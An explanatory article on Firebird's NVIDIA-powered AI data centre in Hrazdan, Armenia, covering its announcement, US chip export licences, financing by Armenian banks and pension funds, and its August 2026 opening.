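# Firebird's NVIDIA-powered AI data centre in Armenia and the US chip export licences behind it

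## The announcement of June 2025 and the first doubts

Firebird is a US company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). It works from San Francisco and Yerevan, the capital of Armenia, and opened its first data centre in the Armenian town of Hrazdan in August 2026. The centre's chips come from NVIDIA, the American firm that dominates the market for AI processors. The US government controls the export of such chips, so the project has needed US licences. Firebird has also announced a much larger expansion but has not yet built it. Nikol Pashinyan, Armenia's prime minister, has called the project the country's largest technology investment.

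Firebird came out of what it called "stealth" on 11 June 2025, at NVIDIA's developer conference in Paris, and announced with the Armenian government a "vision" for a $500 million AI data centre. The press release, which takes up most of Armenpress' *Firebird announces major strategic collaboration with Armenia, NVIDIA in AI*, contains few firm details. Firebird planned to start in 2026 with "thousands" of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at a site with room to grow beyond 100 megawatts (MW). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most AI models, and Blackwell was NVIDIA's current generation. Megawatts here measure how much electricity a data centre can draw at one moment. A site drawing 100 MW around the clock would use 876 gigawatt-hours in a year.

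Firebird called the planned centre an "AI factory", NVIDIA's name for a data centre that exists mainly to train and run AI models. Rev Lebaredian, the NVIDIA vice president who championed the project, explained that data goes in, the GPUs process it, and tokens come out (Shahrigian, 2025, *Nvidia chips in millions for AI factory in Armenia*). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models read and write, and a centre that can produce more of them can earn more.

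The release gave 100 MW as a capacity the design should allow for later, but much of the coverage treated it as part of the $500 million project. Within days Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, Armenia's minister of high-tech industry, was doing the same, according to JAMnews' *Armenia aims to become tech hub of South Caucasus*. *Armenia's AI data factory*, a Turkish opinion column (Elbir, 2025), compares Firebird's plan with Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, and puts Colossus at $8 billion for 150 MW, or about $53 million per megawatt. Firebird's $500 million spread over 100 MW would come to $5 million per megawatt, which is far too little if xAI's costs are any guide. The centre opened with 18 MW, according to *What the Firebird AI Data Center Means for Armenia's Environment* (Rogers, 2026), and $500 million spread over that capacity is roughly $28 million per megawatt.

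Armenia was a small part of NVIDIA's announcements that day. The main press release from NVIDIA (2025) led with France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany, though Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed Firebird in his keynote among the companies building AI infrastructure with NVIDIA. ABI Research's *NVIDIA GTC in Paris Brings a Boost* counts the Armenian project among several European deals and classes Firebird as a neocloud, a company that buys GPUs in bulk and rents out their computing time. NVIDIA also named Firebird, which had not yet built its first data centre, as a contributor to DGX Cloud Lepton, a new platform for giving developers access to GPUs from many providers, including Amazon's cloud business.

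### The founders and their partners

Razmig Hovaghimian, Firebird's co-founder and chief executive, came from consumer technology. Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry published a profile of him, *Razmig Hovaghimian, one of the most influential Armenians in Silicon Valley*, when it gave him an Armenian passport. The profile lists senior posts at the Japanese internet group Rakuten and a sports-technology company, Play Time, through which he works with the footballer Lionel Messi's foundation.

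His co-founder, Alexander Yesayan, is a telecoms businessman from Yerevan. In 2007 he co-founded Ucom, an Armenian internet provider. Ucom bought the mobile operator Orange Armenia, and Yesayan ran it for seven months while the two companies merged, according to *ALEXANDER YESAYAN*, a profile from WITSA, an international association of technology industry bodies. He later co-founded Team Telecom Armenia. In the published biographies, this telecoms work is the closest either founder comes to experience with large infrastructure.

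Team Group, the parent company of Team Telecom Armenia, was one of the announced partners and was to supply network connections and technical expertise. It also runs Imagine Broadband in Ireland and holds shares in SkyTel in Georgia. Team Telecom Armenia's *Team Group, NVIDIA, and Firebird Announce a $500 Million Megaproject* (2025) quotes Yesayan only as co-founder of Team Group. By September, Armenian officials were describing him as a co-founder of Firebird. Team Group and Firebird therefore had a founder in common, which readers of the June announcements could easily have missed.

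The best-known participant was Noubar Afeyan, who heads the American venture firm Flagship Pioneering and co-founded the vaccine maker Moderna. His Afeyan Foundation for Armenia joined as "founding investor", and he became a strategic adviser. Neither Firebird nor Team Group said in its release how much the foundation was investing.

Lebaredian, who is of Armenian descent and has taken Armenian citizenship, was the link to NVIDIA. In Armenpress' *Firebird AI deal could propel Armenia into world's top five*, from April 2026, he dates the idea to 2018, when he travelled to Armenia to see Pashinyan, whom a popular revolution had just brought to power. "Many unsuccessful attempts" followed. In a post of 12 June 2025 that OC Media (2025) reproduces, Pashinyan wrote that Huang's visit to Yerevan in 2023 had sparked the project. Both accounts can be true, since Lebaredian had been lobbying for years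 by the time Huang, his boss, arrived.

On the evidence from 2025, NVIDIA was a supplier to the project, although some press coverage made it sound like the investor. Shahrigian writes of "Nvidia's plans", and a 16-year-old student at an Armenian AI camp told Shahrigian it was surprising that NVIDIA had invested so much. Nothing the partners said in 2025 supports the idea that it was the investor. ARKA's *Armenia to become major player* (2025), from 1 July, reports that Firebird would own the centre and buy the equipment from NVIDIA, with the computer maker Dell also taking part. In November Hovaghimian said that Firebird would raise the debt and equity for the first phase itself. Zartonk Media's *U.S. Approves NVIDIA Chip Exports for Armenia's $500 Million AI Supercomputing Center* (2025) reports that he declined to say whether NVIDIA would put in money. NVIDIA was unusually involved for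 a supplier, with a vice president who had pushed for the project for years and promoted it in public.

### What the "public-private partnership" amounted to

Firebird's release promised a "$500 million public-private partnership with the Armenian government", which suggests that the state would share the cost or the ownership. But at a cabinet meeting shortly after the announcement, Hayrapetyan said that ministers had not made a final decision about the form of their involvement, according to Armenpress' *Multi-million dollar AI project discussed at Cabinet meeting*. He told reporters that they were considering whether to provide land, offer electricity on favourable terms or tie the centre to a particular sector of the economy. bne IntelliNews' *Armenia announces $500mn AI supercomputing hub with NVIDIA and Firebird* (2025) predicted that the government would offer land, tax incentives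 and simpler procedures. Pashinyan proposed a site in Academic City, the university district that his government is planning near Yerevan.

Firebird bought private land in Hrazdan instead. As far as the public record shows, the state's help was mostly political and administrative. It backed the project in the talks with Washington and provided the services of Enterprise Armenia, a government-founded body that helps foreign investors deal with the bureaucracy. In April 2026 the state also became a customer, with a contract to buy $25 million of computing time for researchers and start-ups. That is a real contribution, but it makes the government a buyer and sponsor of the project rather than the co-investor that the June wording implied.

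### Armenia before the project

Armenia has about 3 million people and few natural resources, and is slightly smaller than Belgium. Its output per head was around $9,000 three months before the announcement (New Eastern Europe, 2025). For decades the country relied on Russia for protection. When Azerbaijan seized the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, Russian peacekeepers did not stop it, and Pashinyan's government has since moved towards the West. It froze its role in the Russian-led military alliance in 2024, and in March 2025 parliament voted to start the process of joining the European Union. Armenia still buys most of its natural gas from Russia.

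The country also has a history in computing. Tovmasyan and Abovyan write in *Armenia's “Stargate”* that Armenian factories built between 30 and 40 percent of the Soviet Union's military computers, though they give no source for the share. They also credit the Mergelyan Institute in Yerevan with the Razdan-2 of 1961, the first Soviet computer to use semiconductors. (Razdan is the Russian form of Hrazdan, the town where Firebird built its data centre.) Most of that industry did not survive the end of the Soviet Union.

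Armenia's tech sector today is mostly software. Shahrigian cites a study by an Armenian non-profit that found more than 1,200 tech companies with $2.3 billion in turnover in 2024. Some are Russian offices that reportedly moved to Armenia to get around the sanctions that followed the invasion of Ukraine. Technology contributes about 7% of GDP, according to *From Bet to Boom*, an article from the diaspora organisation AGBU. NVIDIA was already in Armenia before Firebird's announcement and has had a research centre in Yerevan since 2022.

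### The government's case

Pashinyan called the project "the 'Stargate' of Armenia", after the $500 billion programme of AI data centres that Donald Trump had announced in January 2025. Armenia's project would cost a thousandth as much, but the comparison makes more sense in terms of timing, because the argument in both countries was that building the hardware early would bring an advantage later.

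Lebaredian made this argument at greater length than any minister. In the podcast interview that ARKA reports, he argued that Armenia needs technology to have a good economy, and that without one it will not matter to other countries and so will not be secure. He said AI had opened a small "window" in which Armenia could get ahead. He compared AI with electricity, saying the few countries that had it first did well before it reached everyone else.

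Hayrapetyan predicted that the centre would turn Armenia into a "regional tech hub", and said that the government would set aside part of its capacity for Armenian start-ups, AI specialists and researchers. He said the rest would go to companies around the world as a cloud service, and that several large companies, which he did not name, had already shown interest. Educators at Tumo, a Yerevan centre that teaches technology to teenagers, told Shahrigian that Firebird had invited them to suggest uses for free computing time. They proposed a study of how pupils learn and another on Armenian architecture.

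In November Firebird specified that 20% of capacity would go to Armenian companies and 80% to US firms and global AI developers. The Armenian share is sizeable for a small economy, if Armenian companies can use it. The split also makes the business dependent on foreign customers.

Pashinyan told the cabinet that Armenia could supply up to 100 MW of electricity and that the planners had built this into the project "from the very beginning". Lebaredian said the power would come from the surplus of the country's one nuclear plant. Neither published the calculations, and the question of whether the grid can carry the load became more serious once Firebird's plans grew.

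### What the doubters had to go on

The first doubts concerned Firebird itself. In *Armenia achieves AI breakthrough in efforts to establish innovation hub*, a report for the news site Eurasianet, Thompson (2025) found that the company's website was a single page with no explanatory text. There was also no earlier coverage, because the partners had negotiated in secret. Thompson still thought that NVIDIA's participation gave the venture weight, and saw signs of American backing, as the US embassy in Yerevan had posted a picture of the ambassador with NVIDIA executives the day before the announcement.

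Six months later, Firebird's website still listed no contact details and the company appeared to have no record of building AI data centres, according to *AI Data Center in Hrazdan Proceeds While Environmental Checks Are Bypassed*, a critical Epress.am report from December 2025. The second criticism seems fair, but it would apply to almost any company a few months old, so customers and lenders had to judge the project by its partners.

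The timetable gave sceptics further reason for doubt. Yesayan said in the summer that the goal was "definitely" to have the centre running by the end of 2025, earlier than the release had promised. Armenpress' *Minister Hayrapetyan, Firebird co-founder discuss AI data center project* records that when he met Hayrapetyan on 1 September, less than three months after Pashinyan's assurance about the 100 MW, the two were still discussing the choice of site and how to secure a stable supply of electricity. The site was still not public at the end of September. NVIDIA and the ministry declined Shahrigian's requests for interviews, and Firebird did not answer. Firebird also could not import the chips until Washington granted an export licence, which it did in November. Yesayan's date was never realistic, but the original promise of a 2026 start held.

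By December Firebird had settled on Hrazdan, and the complaints became more specific. The environment ministry told Epress.am that the company had filed no environmental impact documents. Residents had had no public hearing, and a municipal spokesperson said only that such a big international company surely knew what it was doing. Epress.am suggested that this was possible partly because the 2014 law on impact assessments does not explicitly list AI data centres.

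The article's electricity and water figures are weaker, though the missing paperwork and the lack of consultation do not depend on them. It treats 100 MW as the size of the first phase, which overstates the electricity use several times over. It also warns of 1,892,700 litres of cooling water a day, citing Eurasianet. That is exactly half a million US gallons, which looks like a general rule of thumb for data centres. Firebird has since said that its closed-loop system needs 150 tonnes of water in total, because it recirculates the same water.

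Another worry was that the centre might work and still do little for Armenia. Samvel Martirosyan, an Armenian cybersecurity expert, told JAMnews in June 2025 that the country would gain nothing if the centre were "simply installed like a statue" or rented to foreigners as a cheap utility. He did not oppose the project and expected it to bring jobs and tax revenue. He wanted the state to consider cheaper electricity, and thought small countries still had a chance in AI if they moved within a few years. But the benefit would depend on Armenians becoming serious users of the machines. Before the Firebird project existed, the science foundation head in New Eastern Europe had already argued for putting talent ahead of "infrastructure-heavy investments".

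Martirosyan is also the source of the claim that Armenia lacks an AI strategy. JAMnews' *Armenia bets on AI development, but experts warn of lack of strategy* relies on him alone, despite the plural "experts", and dates from after the first US licences. His complaint is mainly about government offices. He says nobody clearly knows how ministries use AI or what data they process, and no unified plan exists for introducing it. He calls the American permission to export the chips "a major achievement", so his criticism is hard to read as a verdict on the data centre.

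### A Turkish view

Elbir's opinion column appeared in the Turkish newspaper *Daily Sabah* on 8 July 2025. Elbir, who works at the Center for Eurasian Studies, a think tank in Ankara, sees the project as a move in a regional contest and argues that an Armenian AI hub would challenge Azerbaijan, Türkiye's ally, whose economy depends on energy. It would also complicate Türkiye's own hopes of leading the region in technology, in Elbir's view. Elbir recommends faster investment in data centres in Istanbul and Ankara and joint technology projects with Azerbaijan. Elbir also objects to Afeyan personally because of his work to commemorate what the column calls "World War I events". Armenians and many governments call those events the Armenian genocide, a term Türkiye rejects.

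Elbir claims in the column that Ruben Vardanyan, a Russian-Armenian billionaire in Azerbaijani detention since 2023, is financing the data centre together with Afeyan. Neither Firebird nor Team Group named Vardanyan as a backer, and the column's only evidence is that the two men had supported charities and a school years earlier.

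## The US export licences, August 2025 to February 2026

Although Firebird is an American company, it needed export licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. Each licence lets a named user in a named country receive a controlled item. BIS granted Firebird a licence in November 2025 and another, for far more chips, in February 2026.

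### Why Armenia needs a licence

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is and where it is going. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are far above the threshold for controls.

BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group A is mostly allies and members of the agreements that limit the spread of weapons technology. Group D is for countries that worry US officials, and its numbered columns show why: D:1 is for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for a US arms embargo. The official table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, lists Armenia in D:1 and D:3, as did BIS's 2021 edition. Azerbaijan, Georgia and Kazakhstan are in the same two columns, and Russia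 is in all five Group D columns.

Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, except the few that also belong to a favoured part of Group A. The rule covers Armenia because it is in D:1. Most D:1 countries are former Soviet republics or current or former communist states, so Armenia is probably there more because of its history than because of anything it has done recently.

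*Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, sets out how BIS would judge licence applications. BIS would presume denial for China, Russia and the other D:5 countries. It would presume approval for countries outside D:5, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in D:5 or Macau. Armenia is not in D:5 and Firebird is American, so although the project needed a licence, the presumption was in favour of approval.

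### The cap that BIS stopped enforcing

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world and divided countries into tiers. The rule put Armenia in the middle tier, along with Saudi Arabia, Israel and Poland, according to OC Media's *US approves Nvidia chip exports for AI supercomputer project in Armenia*.

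eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still contained the standard for that middle tier in June 2026. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country from 2025 to 2027 totalled 790 million TPP, and would refuse after that. Firebird's second licence covered 41,000 chips, so the cap would have allowed about 19,300 TPP per chip. The GB300, the Blackwell product in that licence, is well above that figure, so the second licence alone would have exceeded Armenia's cap. The 6,144 chips of the first phase would have fitted easily. The diffusion rule also had a separate authorisation for vetted data-centre operators, which Firebird could have tried to get.

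None of this was tested, because in May 2025, a month before Firebird's announcement, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explains that BIS had promised a formal notice of repeal but had not yet published one.

In practice, the restrictions were lifted for Poland but not for Armenia, although OC Media writes that they "have since been lifted". BIS explains in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) that it kept enforcing the licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, again with the exceptions for favoured members of Group A. Armenia was therefore in roughly the same position as in 2023. It needed a licence, BIS presumed approval, and no cap applied. BIS has not said publicly which standard it used for Firebird,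 but the 2023 policy and the unenforced text both favoured approving the first licence.

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026, according to an investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The repeal did not help Armenia, because the accompanying rule restored the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

### The memorandum of August 2025

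On 8 August 2025 Pashinyan was in Washington to sign a peace declaration with Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev. Armenia and the United States signed three memorandums the same day, including one on AI and semiconductors. Pashinyan's office released the texts, and Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S* prints them in full.

The most important passage for Firebird is in the purpose clause, where the two governments agree to "work towards achieving the necessary conditions required to elevate Armenia's assessed status" in the US export control system. The cautious wording sets no date and does not specify the conditions or which country group Armenia might move to. In August 2026 Armenia was still in country groups D:1 and D:3.

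Another clause commits the two sides to cooperate to "define, identify and prevent diversion of artificial intelligence resources". Diversion means licensed chips, or access to them, reaching a user or country that the licence does not allow. "Resources" could cover rented computing time as well as hardware, though the text does not specify this. Another of the memorandums, on transport and borders, is also relevant to diversion because it offers Armenia's customs and border services American help against smuggling.

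The AI memorandum does not mention Firebird, NVIDIA or any data centre. It states that nothing in it "gives rise to rights or obligations under international or domestic law". It runs for a year at a time, with three expected renewals, and either government can end it with 60 days' notice. The first year ended on 8 August 2026, the day the Hrazdan centre opened.

In ARKA's *Pashinyan* (2026), a report from the day of the second licence, Pashinyan says the project will go ahead "thanks to the memorandum". He may well be right politically, but legally BIS could have granted or refused the licences with or without the memorandum.

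### The first licence, November 2025

Bloomberg reported the first licence on 19 November 2025, and Firebird (2025) confirmed it the next day. The approval covered Blackwell GPUs for the $500 million investment, which Firebird now called the initial phase of a "multi-billion-dollar megaproject". Dell would build the servers. Firebird did not say how many chips BIS had approved.

Presidents are rarely involved in export licences, but the release thanks Trump by name, along with his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It then thanks the State Department, the US embassy, BIS and the Armenian ambassador in Washington.

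In Armenpress' *Armenian Prime Minister thanks Trump for greenlighting Nvidia exports for major project*, Pashinyan says that he had recently raised the exports with Trump because investors had "certain concerns regarding the procedures", and that the White House "responded promptly and appropriately". He did not say what the concerns were. They may only have been about a slow application, but the White House's involvement would be more serious if investors were unhappy with the conditions BIS wanted to attach.

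Hovaghimian told Bloomberg that "now that we've figured out the [export] standards", Firebird could keep to them in other markets, and that it was already talking to BIS about similar approvals elsewhere. This suggests that BIS asked Firebird to meet specific requirements, but Hovaghimian did not describe them.

### The second licence, February 2026

US Vice President JD Vance announced the second licence in Yerevan on 9 February 2026, at a press briefing with Pashinyan, Lebaredian and Firebird's founders. Vance said the United States had "proudly approved" the deal, and that most countries did not have such chips. According to the company's statement in Hetq's *Firebird, U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*, the licence allowed the sale and delivery of another 41,000 GB300 GPUs for a project that Firebird now put at $4 billion.

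The new chips and the 6,144 from the first phase would bring the enlarged project to about 47,000 GPUs, although The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory* (2026) gives the total as roughly 50,000.

It is less clear whether the $4 billion covers the expansion alone or the whole project. The headline of bne IntelliNews' *US firm Firebird to expand AI supercomputing hub in Armenia* (2026) gives it as the cost of the expansion, but the article's text describes the expansion as the second phase of a $4 billion project. The second reading fits the numbers better. Subtracting the first phase's $500 million leaves $3.5 billion for 41,000 GPUs, or about $85,000 each, which is close to the first phase's cost of about $81,000 per GPU.

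Firebird also said the expansion would give Armenia one of the world's five largest GPU clusters, but it published no ranking to support this. The claim is hard to believe because several US companies were already running or building clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more.

A licence permits shipment but does not show that Firebird had ordered the 41,000 chips or had the money for them. It also covers a particular product. Firebird has since planned a second site around Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, which could need a new licence or a change to the existing one.

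### What is known about the terms

Almost everything public about the licences comes from Firebird or from politicians. They have disclosed the recipient, the country, the general type of chip and, for the second licence, the number of chips. Neither BIS nor Firebird has published the text of either licence, which is normal because US law keeps most licensing information confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check what Firebird has promised.

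Firebird has disclosed one condition on use. In PAN.am's *Firebird AI denies Russian claims about intelligence activities*, the company says its US licence restricts the computing power "exclusively to civilian purposes". It was responding in October 2026 to a Russian official's allegation that Western intelligence agencies could use the centre, so it had an obvious reason to stress this condition. The condition is still plausible, because BIS asks for something similar elsewhere. Firebird refers to a single licence, so it is unclear whether both licences contain the condition.

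The other licence terms are not public, including whether US officials may inspect the Hrazdan site, whether Firebird must report who its customers are, and which foreign cloud customers it must turn away.

The rules for China give some idea of the conditions BIS can set. In January 2026, between Firebird's two licences, BIS began to consider sales to China of some less powerful chips, such as NVIDIA's H200. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider et al., 2026) describes the published conditions. The exporter must show that the recipient screens its customers well enough to prevent remote access by prohibited users. It must also identify any intended cloud customers that are based, or have parent companies, in Russia, Iran, Belarus and several other countries, describe the site's physical security, and declare that the chips are not for military use.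 BIS may have set Firebird similar conditions, stricter ones because Blackwell chips are more powerful, or looser ones because the chips are going to Armenia rather than China.

### Could the chips end up serving Russia?

Armenia borders Iran and belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union led by Russia. In March 2023 the US Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments jointly warned exporters that restricted goods were reaching Russia through several places, including Armenia.

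Smuggling the hardware out of Hrazdan would be difficult because Firebird's GPUs sit in liquid-cooled servers in one building, and both the suppliers and the American owner know how many there should be. Someone might steal a few chips unnoticed, but a theft big enough to help Russia's AI developers would be hard to hide.

Suppliers also need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Russian company in Armenia, such as a Moscow firm with an office in Yerevan. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, such as Russia, wherever the company itself operates.

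Remote access is the bigger weakness. A Russian company could rent a GPU in Hrazdan over the internet instead of importing one, and the civilian-use condition does not obviously prevent this. The condition limits what customers may do with the machines, and a Russian retailer training a model to predict sales is a civilian user. When BIS granted the two licences, the export regulations did not generally require a licence to rent computing time to such a customer. Any protection had to come from the undisclosed licence conditions, US sanctions or Firebird's own checks.

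BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. It requires a licence when a data centre uses advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm discusses the rule mainly as a measure against China, but D:5 also includes Russia.

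How much this helps in Armenia will depend partly on what BIS counts as significant. The rule also may not apply to a company that Russian emigrants founded and run from Yerevan, because its headquarters are not in Russia. Firebird will have to find out who really owns its Armenian customers.

The November rule also exempts some US companies from the licence requirement, but only in five countries that BIS has newly added to the controls, including Malaysia and Singapore. Armenia is not one of the five, so Firebird still has to apply for a licence for its next chips, even though it is a US company.

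### Did politics decide it?

Politics arguably influenced the licensing. Pashinyan raised the matter with Trump, the White House intervened, and the vice president announced the second licence in person. The Next Web describes the approval as a way for the United States to place computing power in a region where it has had little influence.

That explains why Washington would want to approve the licences, but it does not show that BIS would otherwise have refused them. Since 2023, BIS's stated policy for a country like Armenia had been to presume approval. Pashinyan's own account describes procedures and a prompt reply, which sounds more like speeding up an application than reversing a rejection. Politicians probably influenced the speed of the first licence and the staging of the second. Without the application files, nobody outside the government can say whether they also softened the conditions.

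The Trump administration's decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had the clearest effect of any political decision, though it had nothing to do with Armenia. If the rule had been enforced, its cap would have been an obstacle to the second licence however good Firebird's safeguards were.

### The comparison with Saudi Arabia and the UAE

In the same week as Firebird's first licence, the Commerce Department announced that the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The claim that only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had previously received comparable approval is therefore a stretch for Firebird's first licence, but it holds for the second, which was larger than either of those allowances.

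BIS does not publish a list of the licences it grants, so it may have granted others. After May 2025, most countries did not need a licence. NVIDIA could sell Blackwell chips to a data centre in France or Poland without one, provided the buyer had no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. Armenia joined a small group of countries that needed permission and got it for tens of thousands of chips. This is unusual, but it does not give Armenia better access to the chips than most of Europe has.

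In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, one of the favoured parts of Group A. BIS cited close military ties, the UAE's own system of trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there. But it kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, except for government agencies and a list of approved companies. So even if Armenia achieved the higher status that the memorandum describes, a better country group would not automatically free Firebird from applying for licences.

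## Financing, construction and opening, March to August 2026

Builders broke ground in Hrazdan at about the time Vance announced the second licence. Firebird signed the main loan for the first phase later, on 26 March 2026, when six Armenian institutions agreed to lend it $300 million. Evocabank (2026), one of the six, called it the first syndicated loan in Armenian banking history. In a syndicated loan, several lenders share the risk of lending to a large borrower under one agreement.

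### The lenders

Ardshinbank arranged the loan and lent alongside Acba Bank, Evocabank, Fast Bank and two asset managers, Amundi-Acba and C-Quadrat Ampega. Fast Bank lent $30 million. Acba Bank lent $25 million and Amundi-Acba $20 million, according to ARKA's *Acba Group invested $45 million in the creation of an AI factory* (2026). That leaves $225 million from Ardshinbank, Evocabank and C-Quadrat Ampega, whose individual shares are not public.

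Ameriabank, which was not in the syndicate, announced its own $60 million in financing on the same day. Ameriabank (2026) described this as the launch of the financing process. If the $60 million was in addition to the syndicate's money, Armenian institutions lent Firebird a total of $360 million.

Evocabank in March and Ardshinbank after the opening both put the cost of the first phase at $450 million, while the high-tech ministry has kept to the original $500 million. On those figures, Armenian lenders covered between 72% and 80% of the cost. The rest presumably came from shareholders such as the Afeyan Foundation, in amounts still undisclosed.

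That is a lot of debt for a company that had never run a data centre. The lenders' announcements do not give the interest rate, the repayment date or the collateral. The GPUs would be the obvious collateral, but they lose value quickly, and Epress.am notes that operators typically replace such equipment every three to five years. Repayment therefore depends mostly on Firebird finding customers. Tovmasyan and Abovyan take the loan as evidence that Firebird's "capital base is real", but Firebird has to pay that money back.

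Martin Galstyan, who chairs Armenia's central bank, attended the signing and praised the lenders for being able to assess a project of this size. The central bank supervises the banks that made the loan. I would not read much into a speech at a ceremony, but his praise would make it awkward for the central bank to find fault with the loan later.

### Pension savings

Amundi-Acba's *First direct investment in AI Infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the company's $20 million comes from the pension funds it manages. The company describes the syndicate as the first direct investment commitment by pension funds since Armenia amended its pension law in March 2025. It also says it paid the consultancy AFRY out of its own profits to examine the project beforehand. AFRY's findings are not public.

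Many of the savers did not choose to join. According to ARKA's *Pension as an Investment* (2025), everyone born in Armenia after 1 January 1974 belongs to the pension system automatically, and Amundi-Acba and C-Quadrat Ampega manage the contributions. C-Quadrat Ampega's part of the loan is therefore probably pension money too, though its size is unknown.

The known exposure is small. Amundi-Acba reports that its pension funds grew by 180 billion drams in 2025 and that 40% of this was investment income, which is nearly $200 million at the August 2026 exchange rate. If Firebird repaid nothing, savers would lose about a tenth of that income. The expansion is a bigger concern, because it will cost billions and Armenian institutions may be asked to lend again.

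### CoreWeave, NVIDIA and circular financing

The American company CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, also invested in Firebird earlier in 2026. On the day of the opening, Firebird (2026) announced that NVIDIA "intends to invest" as well, though the summary at the top of the same press release refers to "NVIDIA's investment" as if it were settled. The size of CoreWeave's stake and the size and terms of NVIDIA's planned stake are not public.

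NVIDIA's plan has revived a common criticism of the AI industry, that suppliers are funding their own customers. If NVIDIA invests $100 million in a cloud company and the company spends it on NVIDIA's GPUs, NVIDIA records $100 million in sales paid for with its own cash. If its backing also persuades banks to lend the company $300 million for GPUs, NVIDIA's sales rise by $400 million in total. Critics call this circular financing and worry that it makes demand for chips look stronger than it is, because some of the orders do not depend on anyone wanting to rent the machines. If renters fail to appear, NVIDIA loses both its investment and its future orders, and the banks are left with bad loans.

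The Next Web places Firebird in this pattern. It reports that NVIDIA committed more than $40 billion to stakes in AI companies in 2026, including a $2.1 billion warrant (a right to buy shares) in the data-centre company IREN.

There is a reasonable case for such deals. Suppliers of expensive equipment have long helped their customers pay for it. A new company in a small country will struggle to raise billions from investors who know neither the company nor the country. NVIDIA understands the product and can judge whether the site works. A supplier that owns shares in its customer also loses money if the customer fails, which gives NVIDIA a reason to choose carefully. The arrangement stops being circular once outsiders pay enough to rent the GPUs.

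The criticism mostly does not apply to Firebird's first phase, because NVIDIA announced its intention to invest only after the centre was built, and Armenian lenders had paid for most of it. CoreWeave's money is a partial exception, since NVIDIA has also invested in CoreWeave. The criticism applies more to the expansion, where NVIDIA's money could help pay for tens of thousands of NVIDIA chips.

### The state as a customer

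The Armenian government's $25 million purchase of computing time runs over five years. According to the Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *$25 million investment to boost AI innovations in Armenia* (2026), start-ups, research groups, universities and individual specialists will apply through the ministry's online AI Virtual Institute, which will vet them and share out the resources.

The ministry has not published a price per hour or a number of GPUs, so the size of the purchase has to be estimated. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, $25 million buys 6.25 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to about 143 GPUs running continuously for five years (43,800 hours), or 2.3% of the 6,144 in Hrazdan. At $2 an hour the government would get about 285 GPUs (4.6%), and at $6 about 95 (1.5%).

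A price much below $2 per GPU-hour is unlikely unless Firebird is subsidising the state. Spreading the $500 million cost over 6,144 GPUs and five years of constant use gives $1.86, before electricity, staff and interest.

Firebird has promised 20% of its capacity to Armenia, which would be about 1,230 GPUs. The state's $25 million would cover that many only at a price of about 46 cents per GPU-hour. Armenian companies and institutions will have to buy most of the domestic share themselves unless Firebird discounts it heavily.

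For Armenian researchers, 143 modern GPUs would still be a big improvement. An earlier state university project obtained 64 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, which then made up the region's largest supercomputer, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), PAN.am's summary of a long article by the news agency. The contract is worth much less to Firebird, bringing in $5 million a year against $360 million of loans.

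There is no public record of the state also granting a tax break or cheaper electricity. Rogers writes of "unprecedented diplomatic and fiscal support" but does not name a fiscal measure. Tovmasyan and Abovyan mention an electricity subsidy and regulatory concessions only in a pessimistic scenario. Unpublished agreements could include such terms, but for now the computing contract is the only financial support with a known value.

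### What opened on 8 August

The opening came slightly later than planned. In June, the ministry still expected a July launch. Pashinyan attended, along with Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and the American chargé d'affaires. Firebird listed Jensen Huang among the speakers, but NVIDIA did not list him among the attendees, so he may have spoken by video.

Yesayan said the site had been empty "just over six months" earlier. That counts from the start of building work; the first plans were more than a year old. It is still fast compared with the university's 64 chips, which took more than a year to get running because nobody in Armenia had experience of building data centres. Firebird had the advantage of power lines near its site, and NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* attributes some of the speed to quick deliveries of electrical equipment.

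The data centre contains 6,144 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in Dell PowerEdge servers. Schneider Electric supplied the switchgear, which distributes the current and cuts it off if there is a fault, and the backup units that keep the servers running if the power fails. Vertiv provided the cooling, and Team Telecom Armenia provided the fibre-optic connection.

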